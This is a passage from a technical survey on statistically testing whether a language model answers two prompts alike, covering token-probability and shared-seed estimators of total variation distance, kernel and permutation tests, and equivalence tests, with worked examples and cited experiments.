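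In the follow-up, Agarwal and colleagues also look for a way to obtain an automaton from a language model. They rewrite the attention step of a simplified one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, as a network that reads one symbol at a time, then approximate that network with a weighted automaton. The method fills in a table with a row and a column for every string up to the cut-off length, so the computation it needs also grows exponentially with that length. They have not run it on a real transformer, and they identify this growth as the main obstacle. For long texts from real models, it is more promising to get more information from each query, by choosing the text that the model continues or by reading its token probabilities.

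## How much do token probabilities or a shared random seed save?

Testers can learn little from finished answers about the distance between two distributions over long texts, because sampled texts almost never repeat. They can do much better if they can query the model in the middle of an answer. If they can also read token probabilities, they need only a few hundred answers, however long the answers are. Testers who can't see probabilities but control the random numbers can run both prompts with the same seed, which is very efficient for short answers but much less so for long ones.

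### Three kinds of access

Price and colleagues measure the cost of estimating a total variation (TV) distance in *queries*. Each query asks about the next token after a text that the tester chooses. They consider three kinds of access:

- *Sampling.* The server draws one token from the next-token distribution. To learn the distribution, the tester has to repeat the query and count.
- *Exact probabilities* (logit access). The server returns the whole next-token distribution.
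- *Noisy probabilities.* The server returns a distribution with small random errors, which average out to zero over repeated queries.

The paper compares two models, or two serving programs that run the same model. Its algorithms work unchanged for one model under two prompts, because they use only the next-token distributions of the two sources. To find out how M(·|x) and M(·|x′) continue a partial answer, the tester sends x followed by that partial answer, then x′ followed by the same partial answer. The algorithms assume that every answer has n tokens, so the tester pads shorter answers with end markers.

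### Estimating the distance from probability ratios

As before, P is the answer distribution for x and Q is the one for x′. The TV is the total probability that answers lose between P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = Σ max(0, P(a) − Q(a)) = Σ P(a) × max(0, 1 − Q(a)/P(a)).

The second sum is an average over answers drawn from P, so the tester can estimate it by sampling answers to x, computing each answer's probability after x and after x′, and averaging max(0, 1 − Q(X)/P(X)). To get Q(X), the tester appends the sampled answer to x′ and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

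In the Great Wall example, the probability of "disagree" falls from 0.80 for x to 0.60 for x′. The ratio is 0.75, so each "disagree" contributes 0.25. The other two answers don't lose probability, so they contribute 0. Since 80% of the answers to x are "disagree", the average is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, the correct TV. The tester doesn't need to sample any answers to x′.

Every value in the average lies between 0 and 1. For N such values, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of ε or more to 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

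N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 738 answers, regardless of vocabulary size or answer length. A tester without token probabilities who samples 10,000 essays with no repeats gets a useless plug-in estimate of 1. Token probabilities let the tester compute an estimate from each essay that is correct on average, even though the tester will never see that essay again.

The estimate also has no upward bias. If P and Q are equal, every value is exactly 0. If P and Q are close, the error is usually much smaller than the guarantee, because values between 0 and 1 with a small average can't vary much. With a TV of 0.02, for example, 738 answers give a standard error of at most about 0.005.

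This distance compares distributions over exact texts, so a value near 0 means that the label distributions are close too, but a large value doesn't mean that they differ.

Token probabilities can also help to compare labels. If a label is a single token, one query after each prompt gives its exact probability. For longer answers, the tester can draw half of the answers after x and half after x′, and give each answer in a class A the value

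2(P(X) − Q(X))/(P(X) + Q(X)),

with 0 for answers outside A. The average of these values is P(A) − Q(A) on average. If no text can occur after both prompts, every value for an answer in A is 2 or −2, and the method reduces to ordinary counting. The more the two sets of texts overlap, the smaller the values become and the fewer answers the tester needs. If each Great Wall label were a single text, the gap for "agree" would take a quarter as many answers as counting.

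### What each kind of access costs

With exact probabilities, the tester uses n queries to generate each n-token answer and another n to score it after each prompt. For 738 answers of 500 tokens, the total is about 1.1 million queries. Ignoring constants, the number of queries is n/ε², or 200,000 for these values.

Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on n/ε² queries by more than a constant factor. Their hard case is a model that begins with a few random tokens and then writes a long string that depends on them. Only the token after the string shows whether the two prompts differ for that opening. The tester doesn't know the string, so reaching that token takes about n queries and gives one yes-or-no answer. Estimating what share of openings have a difference is like estimating the bias of a coin, which takes about 1/ε² such answers.

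With sampling access, the tester must estimate every token probability by drawing the next token r times and counting. The estimated probability of an answer is a product of n such estimates, so their errors compound. If at most K tokens are possible at each step, the relative variance of one estimate is on average less than K/r, and over n tokens it adds up to about nK/r. Keeping this total at or below about 1 requires r to be at least about nK. For n = 500 and K = 20, that means 10,000 draws at each of 500 positions, or 5 million queries to score one answer after one prompt. Scoring 1/ε² = 400 answers takes 2 billion queries.

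The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Here σ is the typical relative error of a noisy probability.

| Access | Enough queries | Queries any method needs | n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities, σ = 0.02 | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | n × max(1, σ²)/ε² | 200,000 to 240,000 |
| Sampling | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² | 4 million to 2 billion |

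Even 2 billion queries is far fewer than finished answers alone would require, since that number grows exponentially with length. It is also far below the bound for the previous best algorithm with sampling access, n³m/ε⁵, where m is the vocabulary size, which is about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries for the Qwen vocabulary.

The lower limit on the number of queries needed with sampling comes from a model that nearly always writes 0. At each step, it has a 1/n chance of writing one of K − 1 other tokens instead, after which it writes only zeros. The two prompts differ only in the probabilities of those other tokens. On average, only one query in n reveals such a token, so comparing their distributions takes n times as many queries as it would with direct samples.

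Nobody knows where the required number of samples lies between the two limits, which differ by a factor of n, or 500 here. A result on a related problem suggests that this gap will be hard to close. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2026) shows that estimating the probability of a single string of n zeros and ones to within a relative error of ε takes on the order of n²/ε² next-token samples, and that no algorithm can do better. However, this doesn't settle how many samples are needed to estimate a distance, which may not require an accurate probability for every string.

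### Noise, repeated scoring and the multilevel scheme

Real servers fall between exact probabilities and pure sampling because the probabilities they return for the same text can vary with traffic, as the first section explained. The table suggests that this variation adds little to the amount of data needed as long as nσ² is well below 1. For 500 tokens, σ must be well below 0.045. In one of the paper's tests with vLLM, σ was 0.019.

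Noise in the token probabilities still distorts the result if the tester ignores it. Suppose each token probability is off by about 2%, independently of the others. Over 500 tokens, the errors combine to about √500 × 2%, or 45%, in the probability of the answer. For two prompts with identical distributions, the estimated TV would be about 0.24 instead of 0, because differences caused by noise also count as distance.

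The tester can reduce this error by scoring the same answer repeatedly and averaging the probabilities at each position. Averaging sixteen readings cuts the typical error to a quarter, and the false distance in this example to about 0.06. A real difference between the prompts doesn't shrink this way, so the estimate levels off instead of continuing to fall as the number of readings grows.

For noisy probabilities, Price and colleagues replace the ratio Q/P, which can become enormous when the estimate of P is close to zero. They draw half of the answers after each prompt and average

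|P(X) − Q(X)|/(P(X) + Q(X)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. In the Great Wall example, this is 0.5 for "agree" and 1/7 for "disagree". The two answers make up 20% and 70% of the combined sample, so the average is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, as it should be.

Scoring every answer with many readings is wasteful, because most of the uncertainty comes from which answers the tester happened to draw. The *multilevel* scheme spends the readings more carefully:

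1. Score a large number of answers roughly, with few readings per token, and take the average.
2. For about half as many new answers, compute both a rough score and a score with twice as many readings. Average the differences between the two scores.
3. For half as many again, compare that finer score with one that doubles the readings once more, and continue in this way.
4. Add all the average differences to the first average.

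The intermediate scores cancel, so the total has the small bias of the finest score. The differences vary little from one answer to the next, so a few answers are enough to estimate them. Each level uses half as many answers as the one before and twice as many readings per answer, so every level uses about the same number of readings. The tester repeats the procedure a few times and takes the median to guard against an unlucky run.

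For sampling access, the scheme reduces the number of queries from about n²K/ε⁴ to n²K/ε². With n = 500, K = 20 and ε = 0.05, the number falls from 800 billion to 2 billion, ignoring logarithmic factors. The practical saving is smaller for noisy probabilities. In an artificial test with little noise, four levels matched the accuracy of a single level with about a seventh of the queries. On real engines, the scheme reduced queries by at most a factor of about 1.3 compared with the best fixed number of readings.

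In the artificial test, the answers were strings of 128 zeros and ones, constructed so that the true TV was 0.388. Reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with sampling access as with exact probabilities. The gap widens for smaller errors. According to the fitted curves, halving the error takes about four times as many queries with exact probabilities and nearly nine times as many with sampling.

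Estimating by sampling is even harder with real text. In the paper's Qwen data, the least likely token in a typical 500-token answer had a probability of about 1 in 1,250. A simple sampling estimate was still far too low after 250,000 draws per answer. One likely reason is that if the draws miss such a token after both prompts, both estimated probabilities are zero, which counts as no difference.

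Testers who run their own server also need to check that it scores answers the same way it generates them. The quickest way to score a finished answer is to submit it and request all its token probabilities in one call. When Price and colleagues tried this on SGLang, the call assigned probability zero to 37% of the answers that SGLang had just generated. Repeating the call doesn't help, because the error is nearly the same each time. They instead made the server generate each answer again token by token, recording the probabilities at each step before replacing the server's choice with the token from the original answer. No answer then had a probability of zero.

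### Which commercial services still return token probabilities?

According to OpenAI's guide, the restriction on GPT-6 Astra mentioned in the first section applies to every GPT-6 model while its reasoning is on. Developers can't switch reasoning off on Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A tester may therefore still be able to read token probabilities from these last three, but only for answers without a chain of thought.

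Support for token probabilities has been unreliable even where it exists. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tried several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. They could get the probability of the chosen token, but on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, requests for two or more alternative tokens caused server errors. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

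Google's interface no longer returns token probabilities for the Gemini 3 models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault, since the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply was that the interface is working as intended.

A partial list of probabilities is enough if the answer is a single token. For the Great Wall question, the tester could read the probabilities of "agree", "disagree" and "unsure" from one request per prompt. For longer answers, the estimator also needs each answer's probability after the other prompt. An interface that returns probabilities only for the tokens the model generates doesn't provide this, unless the tester can submit a partial answer for the model to continue.

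Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. The probability of a final answer is an average over all the chains of thought that could precede it, so the answer's probabilities after one chain aren't enough. The tester could treat the chain as part of the answer, but would then have to be able to read it and place it after the other prompt. In practice, the likelihood-ratio estimator is therefore mainly useful to developers who test their own models and people who run models with downloadable weights.

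### Drawing both answers with the same random numbers

A shared seed makes two answers easier to compare, even if the tester doesn't see the token probabilities. How much it helps depends on how the software uses random numbers to choose tokens.

One common sampling method puts the tokens in a fixed order, gives each a section of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals its probability, and picks the token whose section contains a random number. Suppose there are 20 equally likely tokens, and a change of prompt moves 0.01 of probability from the first token to the last. The TV is only 0.01, but all 19 boundaries between sections shift by 0.01, so the same random number gives different tokens for the two prompts 19% of the time.

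*Gumbel-max sampling* avoids this by giving each token its own random number. If a token has probability p and its random number is u, between 0 and 1, the software computes −ln(u)/p and chooses the token with the smallest result. (The name comes from an equivalent version that adds random values from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the probabilities and picks the maximum.)

It helps to picture a race. Each token has to cover a random distance, −ln(u), at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish wins. The rules for such random distances imply that each token wins with exactly its own probability. With a shared seed, the distances are the same for both prompts and only the speeds change. Here is one draw for the Great Wall prompts:

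| Answer | Distance | Time after x | Time after x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| disagree | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| unsure | 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

With these distances, the model disagrees after x and agrees after x′, because the opinion makes "agree" three times as fast. With most other distances, the same answer wins after both prompts.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give an exact formula for how often the two draws agree:

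Σ 1/(Σ max(P(b)/P(a), Q(b)/Q(a))),

where the outer sum runs over answers a that are possible after both prompts and the inner sum over all answers b. For the Great Wall prompts, this is 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.083 = 0.783, so the answers differ in 21.7% of draws. That is close to the TV of 20%, the smallest rate possible, and less than half the 48% for independent draws.

They also prove that for a single draw, the disagreement rate is never more than

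2 TV/(1 + TV).

Both runs choose a given answer a with a probability of at least min(P(a), Q(a)) divided by the sum of max(P(b), Q(b)) over all answers b. The minimums add up to 1 − TV and the maximums to 1 + TV, so the runs agree with a probability of at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV). The disagreement rate is therefore at most twice the TV. If there are only two possible answers, it equals the TV exactly.

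The factor of two arises because each answer is drawn without looking at the other distribution, and no other use of shared random numbers can avoid it in every case. Suppose there are three prompts and three possible answers. After each prompt, a different answer is impossible and the other two each have a probability of ½, so any two prompts have a TV of ½. The three prompts can't all produce the same answer for any given random numbers, because each answer is impossible after one of them. At most one of the three pairs therefore agrees on each draw, so at least one pair agrees no more than a third of the time, which equals (1 − ½)/(1 + ½).

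Language models usually do better than this worst case. Daliri and colleagues compared the next-token distributions of a large and a small Gemma model at 32 positions for each of several questions, with 20,000 draws at each position. Gumbel-max sampling often came close to the best possible agreement rate.

### What 300 agreeing pairs prove

For any coupling, the TV distance is at most the probability that the two answers differ. A tester can therefore run both prompts with the same seed, repeat with many fresh seeds, and use the disagreement rate as an upper limit on the TV distance. This needs no token probabilities or list of possible answers.

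Suppose the two answers agree for all 300 seeds. If the true disagreement rate were above 1%, the probability of this would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate, and therefore the TV, is at most 1%. With independent answers, the confidence bound in the previous section needs about 30,000 answers per prompt to reach the same conclusion, even if the plug-in estimate is 0.

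Disagreement is harder to interpret, because it may come from a real difference or from an inefficient coupling. For single-token answers, the formula by Daliri and colleagues also gives a lower limit: if Gumbel-max draws differ at a rate d, the TV lies between d/(2 − d) and d. In the Great Wall example, a rate of 21.7% would place the TV between 0.12 and 0.217. The model would then fail a specification that allows a TV of at most 0.05, provided the tester has measured the rate precisely enough.

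The method requires control over the sampler, which limits it in the same way as token probabilities. Commercial services are withdrawing the seed setting, as the first section described, and a seed is of little use unless rounding is also repeatable. On a private server, the random numbers should depend only on the seed and the position in the answer. Otherwise, other requests could use up some of them, and the two runs would no longer have the same random numbers at the same positions.

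*Speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up generation, can also interfere with a shared seed. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together. The standard version preserves the large model's distribution, but the text for a given seed depends on the draft model's proposals. When Daliri and colleagues asked a large Gemma model one question, the standard method's answer changed with the draft model, but the answer from their version, which is based on Gumbel-max sampling, did not.

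### Why the bound is loose for long texts

Two long texts count as different if even one token differs. With a shared seed, a 500-token text still has 500 places where a difference can arise. After the first difference, the model continues from different texts. The shared random numbers may still produce some of the same words, but the whole texts can no longer match. An added word also shifts every later word to a new position, where the model samples it with different random numbers.

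In the earlier example of nearly fair coins, a shared seed makes each of the 500 pairs of tokens differ with probability 0.001, the lowest possible for a single pair. The two texts still differ somewhere 39% of the time, although their TV is at most 0.022. Better coupling of the individual tokens can't reduce the 39%. The best coupling of the whole texts requires choosing many tokens jointly, which a sampler that writes one token at a time doesn't do.

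Comparing labels is usually more useful than comparing texts, because the labels may agree after the wording has diverged, and their disagreement rate is an upper limit on the TV between labels. But if the texts diverge early, the rest of each answer can be almost as random as with separate seeds. In the first section, two independent answers to the plain Great Wall question had different labels 34% of the time. A reasoning model whose long chains of thought nearly always diverge could show a similar rate with a shared seed, even if the user's opinion had no effect on the label probabilities.

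### Shared seeds and average scores

A shared seed can still make an estimate more precise when it is too weak to give a good upper limit. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use it to compare the average scores of two models. Each model's own answer distribution stays the same, so the expected difference between the scores doesn't change. What changes is the variance:

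variance with separate seeds = variance with a shared seed + 2 × covariance of the scores under the shared seed.

If both models tend to succeed or fail on the same seeds, the covariance is positive and sharing seeds reduces the number of samples needed. For paired prompts, the score could be 1 for "agree" and 0 for anything else. In the Great Wall example, the variance of the difference falls from 0.30 with separate seeds to 0.16 with Gumbel-max sampling and a shared seed. This reduces the number of pairs of answers needed for a margin of error of ±0.05 from 460 to about 250. With a shared seed, the difference would always be 0 if the opinion had no effect on the model's probabilities.

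Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the variance falls whenever both models choose between the same two single-token answers, provided the sampler meets a condition that Gumbel-max sampling satisfies. With more possible answers, they prove it for models that are similar enough. They then tested Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in computer science, drawing answers with ten seeds per question. With a shared seed, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between the models' scores with an error of about 0.034.

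The saving reached 75% for more similar models, but there was essentially none for very different ones. These experiments compared models rather than prompts, but the same mathematics applies to both. The saving should therefore be largest when the user's opinion barely changes the next-token distributions, which is also when independent sampling needs the most answers to distinguish the small effect from noise.

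Sharing seeds does change some common measures, including win rates. Suppose a judge sees one answer to x and one to x′ and prefers whichever disagrees with the false claim about the Great Wall, with a tie if both or neither do. With separate seeds, the answer to x wins 32% of the time and the answer to x′ wins 12%. With a shared seed and Gumbel-max sampling, the win rates are 20% and 0%. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the individual win rates depend on how the tester pairs the draws.

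When comparing more than two models, using a shared seed can change their ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions. The models give the preferred answer to the first question with probabilities 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50, and to the second with probabilities 1, 0.90 and 0.89. The third model has the highest average win rate with separate seeds, but the first model has the highest with a shared seed.

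They found a milder version of this in practice, using GPT-4o to judge answers to 500 open-ended questions. A Llama model and its compressed version tied for first place when sampled with separate seeds, but the original ranked first alone when they shared a seed. An invariance requirement that limits a win rate must therefore state how the tester draws the two answers, whereas a bound on the TV means the same thing however they are drawn.

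## Does a test that finds no difference show that two prompts are treated alike?

A test that finds no difference does not show that two prompts are treated alike. Most statistical tests of language models look for evidence that two answer distributions differ, and with too few answers they often miss a real difference. To show that the distributions are close, a tester needs an equivalence test, which assumes that they differ by more than an allowed amount and passes the model only if the data contradict that assumption.

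### What a significance test measures

A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the two answer distributions are equal. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, testers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions differ. Power depends on the size of the difference and the number of answers.

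Suppose a tester collects 20 answers to each of the Great Wall prompts and gets the expected counts, 2 "agree" after x and 6 after x′. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.24. The difference isn't significant, even though the opinion has tripled the rate of the wrong answer. The test detects this effect in only about a quarter of attempts with 20 answers per prompt, but in more than 90% with 100 per prompt.

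Large samples cause the opposite problem. If the opinion raised the rate of "agree" only from 0.100 to 0.105, 100,000 answers per prompt would typically give a p-value of about 0.0002. Paired prompts almost never have exactly equal distributions, so with enough answers a test of equality rejects nearly every pair. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) gives these two problems as the reasons ordinary tests cannot establish closeness. The problems also create a bad incentive, because a company that wants its model to pass such a test can collect fewer answers.

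### Tests that compare whole texts

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether a change of prompt alters the meaning of free-text answers. Their method, called distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps:

1. Draw the same number of answers to x and to x′.
2. Turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a separate model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Score the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
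3. Collect the similarities between pairs of answers to x, and those between an answer to x and an answer to x′. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two collections.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two prompts many times and recompute the divergence each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a divergence at least as large as the original.

The last step is a *permutation test*. If the prompt makes no difference, it doesn't matter which answers carry the label x, so a random split should look much like the real one.

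Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and four others, such as comedian and child, to change them. GPT-4 mostly fitted this pattern. No medical role had a significant effect, while the comedian and a conference reviewer did. The child role had no significant effect either, but its divergence was 0.27, almost the same as the reviewer's significant 0.28, so this result gives little reason to believe that GPT-4 gives the same medical advice when it plays a child.

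The test also found no significant effect for any of the eight roles in long prompts of 800 and 900 tokens. The roles may matter less in long prompts, or the test may have less power there, and the p-values don't show which. Rauba and colleagues warn that a non-significant result doesn't imply that the text distributions are identical.

An older test comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, who wanted to find out whether companies that sell access to a model really serve the model they advertise. The same mathematics works for one model and two prompts. The test uses a *kernel*, a function k that scores the similarity of two texts, and computes the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

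MMD² = average k of two answers to x + average k of two answers to x′ − 2 × average k of one answer to each.

If k is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, this is the squared distance that collision counts estimate. It is 0.08 for the Great Wall labels. That kernel is useless for long texts, which almost never repeat. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two texts have the same token, so they can be partly similar.

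"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" evaluates a test for differences between output distributions on models with compressed weights or watermarked output. Each model continued 25 passages from Wikipedia. With an average of 10 continuations per passage, each up to 50 tokens long, the test's median power was 77.4%. When applied to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, the test found that 11 gave different distributions from the original weights. This doesn't show that the other 20 matched the original weights, because the test had much less power against some changes, such as running a model in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic.

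Later work confirmed that the test misses subtle changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five open models. They scored each test by how often it gave a higher value for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so that guessing scores 0.5:

| Test | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 50-token texts after 25 prompts | 0.670 |
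| Multiple-choice accuracy | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the first token after the prompt "x" | 0.915 |

When weights were removed from the models, log-probability tracking reached a score of 0.9 with a thousandth of them gone, while model equality testing reached it only once about half were gone. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents another alternative, which was more powerful than an MMD test on most of the compressed models in the paper's comparison.

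However, greater sensitivity to any change helps little when comparing paired prompts. Log-probability tracking tests for exact equality, so it would report a difference even when no user could tell the two prompts' answers apart.

### What a kernel or an embedding hides

A kernel test can only detect differences that affect the kernel's scores. The kernel that counts matching positions depends only on how often each token occurs at each position, not on which tokens occur together. Suppose a model answers a question and then rates its confidence. After x, half its replies are "yes, certain" and half are "no, unsure". After x′, half are "yes, unsure" and half are "no, certain". No reply occurs after both prompts, so the TV is 1. But each word is equally common at its position after both prompts, so the MMD is 0, and the test can't detect the difference however many answers are sampled. Gao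 and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel can't separate all distributions. Kernels that can, such as the one that counts only identical texts, may need far more answers to detect a difference.

The test by Rauba and colleagues can miss other differences because it never compares answers to x′ with each other. Suppose that answers to x are half "agree" and half "disagree", that answers to x′ are 90% "agree", and that similarity depends only on whether two answers take the same side. Two answers to x take the same side half the time, and so do one answer to x and one to x′, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The two sets of similarities therefore have the same distribution, although the TV is 0.40. Swapping the prompts would reveal the difference, since two answers to x′ take the same side 82% of the time. MMD avoids the problem by including the similarities among each prompt's own answers.

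The choice of embedding can also decide the result. Rauba and colleagues found no significant effect for any of the four medical roles with an OpenAI embedding, but all four were significant with each of three other embeddings. The choice of distance measure had a similar effect. With three measures, no medical role was significant, and with three others, all four were. The comedian and the child had the largest effects with most of these choices, so the ranking of roles was more stable than the p-values. A tester should fix the embedding and the distance measure before collecting answers, since otherwise it is easy to choose the combination that gives the desired result.

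Tests can also disagree because they count different things as the answer. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study models that use tools such as calendars and email programs. Their test offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks, 50 times in each of 20 situations. They then kept the model the same but added a hidden instruction like those service providers often put before a user's request. Model equality testing reported a difference in 67% of these cases and the rank-based test in 53%, but the tool-choice test reported one in only 7%, close to the 5% expected if the choices had not changed.

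Wang, Zhao and colleagues count the 67% as false alarms because they want to know whether the model is the same. In a test of invariance, the hidden instruction is the change of prompt being tested, and the text tests correctly detect that it changes the text, even where the model's actions stay the same.

### The R.A. Fisher example

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) show how much a harmless rewording can affect a model's answers. They asked a small Llama 3 model whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great, and allowed only "yes" or "no". From 168,700 answers per prompt, they estimated the probability of "yes" at about 0.870 for one wording and 0.948 for another.

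The paper is inconsistent about the wording of the two prompts. In its introduction, they differ only in the dots ("RA Fisher" and "R.A. Fisher"), and both end with "Was he great?" But the caption of the figure that reports the result gives the second prompt as "R.A. Fisher was a statistician. Was he a great man?" A later experiment uses "a great man" in both prompts. The gap of 0.078 may therefore come from the dots, the different ending or both.

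The gap is about 80 times its standard error, so the p-value is practically zero whichever invariance bound the specification sets. The gap would violate a bound of 0.05 but not one of 0.10, so whether it is important depends on the bound. Detecting it doesn't require a large sample either, since about 210 answers per prompt would detect a gap of this size in 80% of attempts. Acharyya and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case where a large sample makes an unimportant difference significant.

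### Comparing a prompt with harmless rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues propose replacing the null hypothesis of equality with a *composite* one, which allows a range of values. Their test checks whether the new prompt's rate of "yes" lies within the range that harmless rewordings of the original prompt produce. The user decides which rewordings are harmless. In the Fisher example, the rewordings combined different titles, such as "Prof.", and different forms of the name with either "was a" or "worked as a" and either "statistician" or "biostatistician".

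The procedure has three stages:

1. Take 20 of the rewordings, collect 50 answers to each, and estimate the lowest and highest rates of "yes".
2. Use this range to choose how many rewordings to test, how many answers to collect for each, and a threshold. The choice should keep false rejections below a set limit and make the power as high as the budget allows.
3. Collect the answers, and reject the new prompt if its rate differs from that of every tested rewording by more than the threshold.

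The number of rewordings matters because a small sample may miss part of the range of harmless rates. If these rates are spread evenly over a range 0.2 wide and the threshold is 0.02, a harmless prompt at the edge of the range is within 0.02 of a random rewording with probability 0.1. A test with m rewordings therefore wrongly rejects that prompt with probability 0.9ᵐ. It takes at least 22 rewordings to keep this probability below 10%, even if the tester knows every rate exactly. The theory assumes an even spread, but the rates measured for the Fisher prompts were uneven.

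In one run with a budget of 5 million answers, the estimated range was 0.898 to 1, and the procedure set the number of rewordings at 26, the answers per rewording at about 192,000 and the threshold at 0.085. The test greatly reduced rejections caused by the dots. It could still detect a change from "statistician" to "geneticist", and was better at detecting a change to "eugenicist", which is further from the original meaning. The full experiment used about 24 million answers, took roughly 100 hours on one GPU and cost about $200.

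The main objection is that a model passes more easily if its answers already vary with the wording. Suppose harmless rewordings of the Great Wall question make one model answer "agree" between 5% and 40% of the time. When the prompt includes the user's opinion, the rate is 30%, well inside this range, so the model passes. Another model stays between 9% and 11% for all the rewordings and rises to 14% when the user states an opinion. With enough answers and a small threshold, the second model fails, although the opinion affects it much less. Adding rewordings to the list can only widen the range, so a developer who writes the list can make the test easier to pass.

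The threshold loosens the test further. With a threshold of 0.085, a prompt with a rate of 0.83 passes if any tested rewording has a rate between 0.83 and 0.915. Because the null hypothesis is still that the new prompt is harmless, a pass may again mean only that the test had too little power.

The range of rates under harmless prompt changes is more useful as a point of comparison. If stating an opinion changes the rate no more than adding two dots does, the model is probably not flattering the user, but it may still be too unstable for the task. A specification can address this instability by also limiting the width of the range.

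### Reversing the burden of proof

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin. Rejecting it is evidence that they differ by less than that margin, and too small a sample makes the model fail instead of pass. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a cheaper version of a medicine works like the original.

The simplest version, for a single rate, is the *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST). With a margin of 0.05, the null hypothesis of one test is that the user's opinion raises the rate of "agree" by 0.05 or more, and the null hypothesis of the other is that it lowers the rate by 0.05 or more. The model passes only if both tests reject their null hypotheses. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) states the usual rule that the larger p-value must be below 0.05, which is the same as requiring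 the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

Suppose a model answers "agree" to 10% of 1,000 copies of x and 12% of 1,000 copies of x′. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1,000) = 0.014.

The observed rise of 0.02 is 2.1 standard errors below 0.05, which gives a p-value of 0.016. It is 5 standard errors above −0.05, which gives a far smaller one. Both are below 0.05, so the model passes. The table shows what happens if the observed rates stay the same and only the number of answers changes:

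| Answers per prompt | p-value for equality | 90% interval for the rise | p-value for equivalence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | −0.053 to 0.093 | 0.25 | Nothing shown |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | −0.003 to 0.043 | 0.016 | Close |
| 10,000 | 0.000006 | 0.013 to 0.027 | below 0.000001 | Different, but close |

With 100 answers, an ordinary test finds no difference, but the data are compatible with a rise of nine percentage points. With 10,000 answers, the ordinary test and the equivalence test both reject their null hypotheses. These results don't contradict each other, because the opinion has an effect smaller than the margin.

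If both observed rates are 0.10, a model needs at least about 195 answers per prompt to pass the equivalence test, even though the rates are identical. If both true rates are 0.10, a 90% chance of passing requires about 780 answers per prompt. If both are near 0.50, where counts vary more, it requires about 2,200.

With three labels, the model meets a TV bound of 0.05 if the probability of each label changes by at most 0.05. A tester can therefore run the procedure for each label and require all three to pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the model can pass wrongly only if a label whose probability changes too much passes its own test. With more labels, the tester can pass the model only when the upper confidence limit on TV, from the section on sample sizes, is below ε. This is also an equivalence test.

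Several recent papers on language models use TOST. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compares models' accuracy in the two languages with a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models that scored high enough to be compared passed the test. Four of them also differed significantly between the languages, by at most 4.8 points. This is similar to a test of paired prompts, but it compares average accuracy, so gains on some puzzles can cancel out losses on others.

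*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that an equivalence test can separate good matches from poor ones. With 635 test cases and a margin of 5 points, a system built on GPT-5.3-chat passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. The best version with GPT-4.1 failed and would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass. But each test case had only one greedy answer, so the results don't account for variation between sampled answers.

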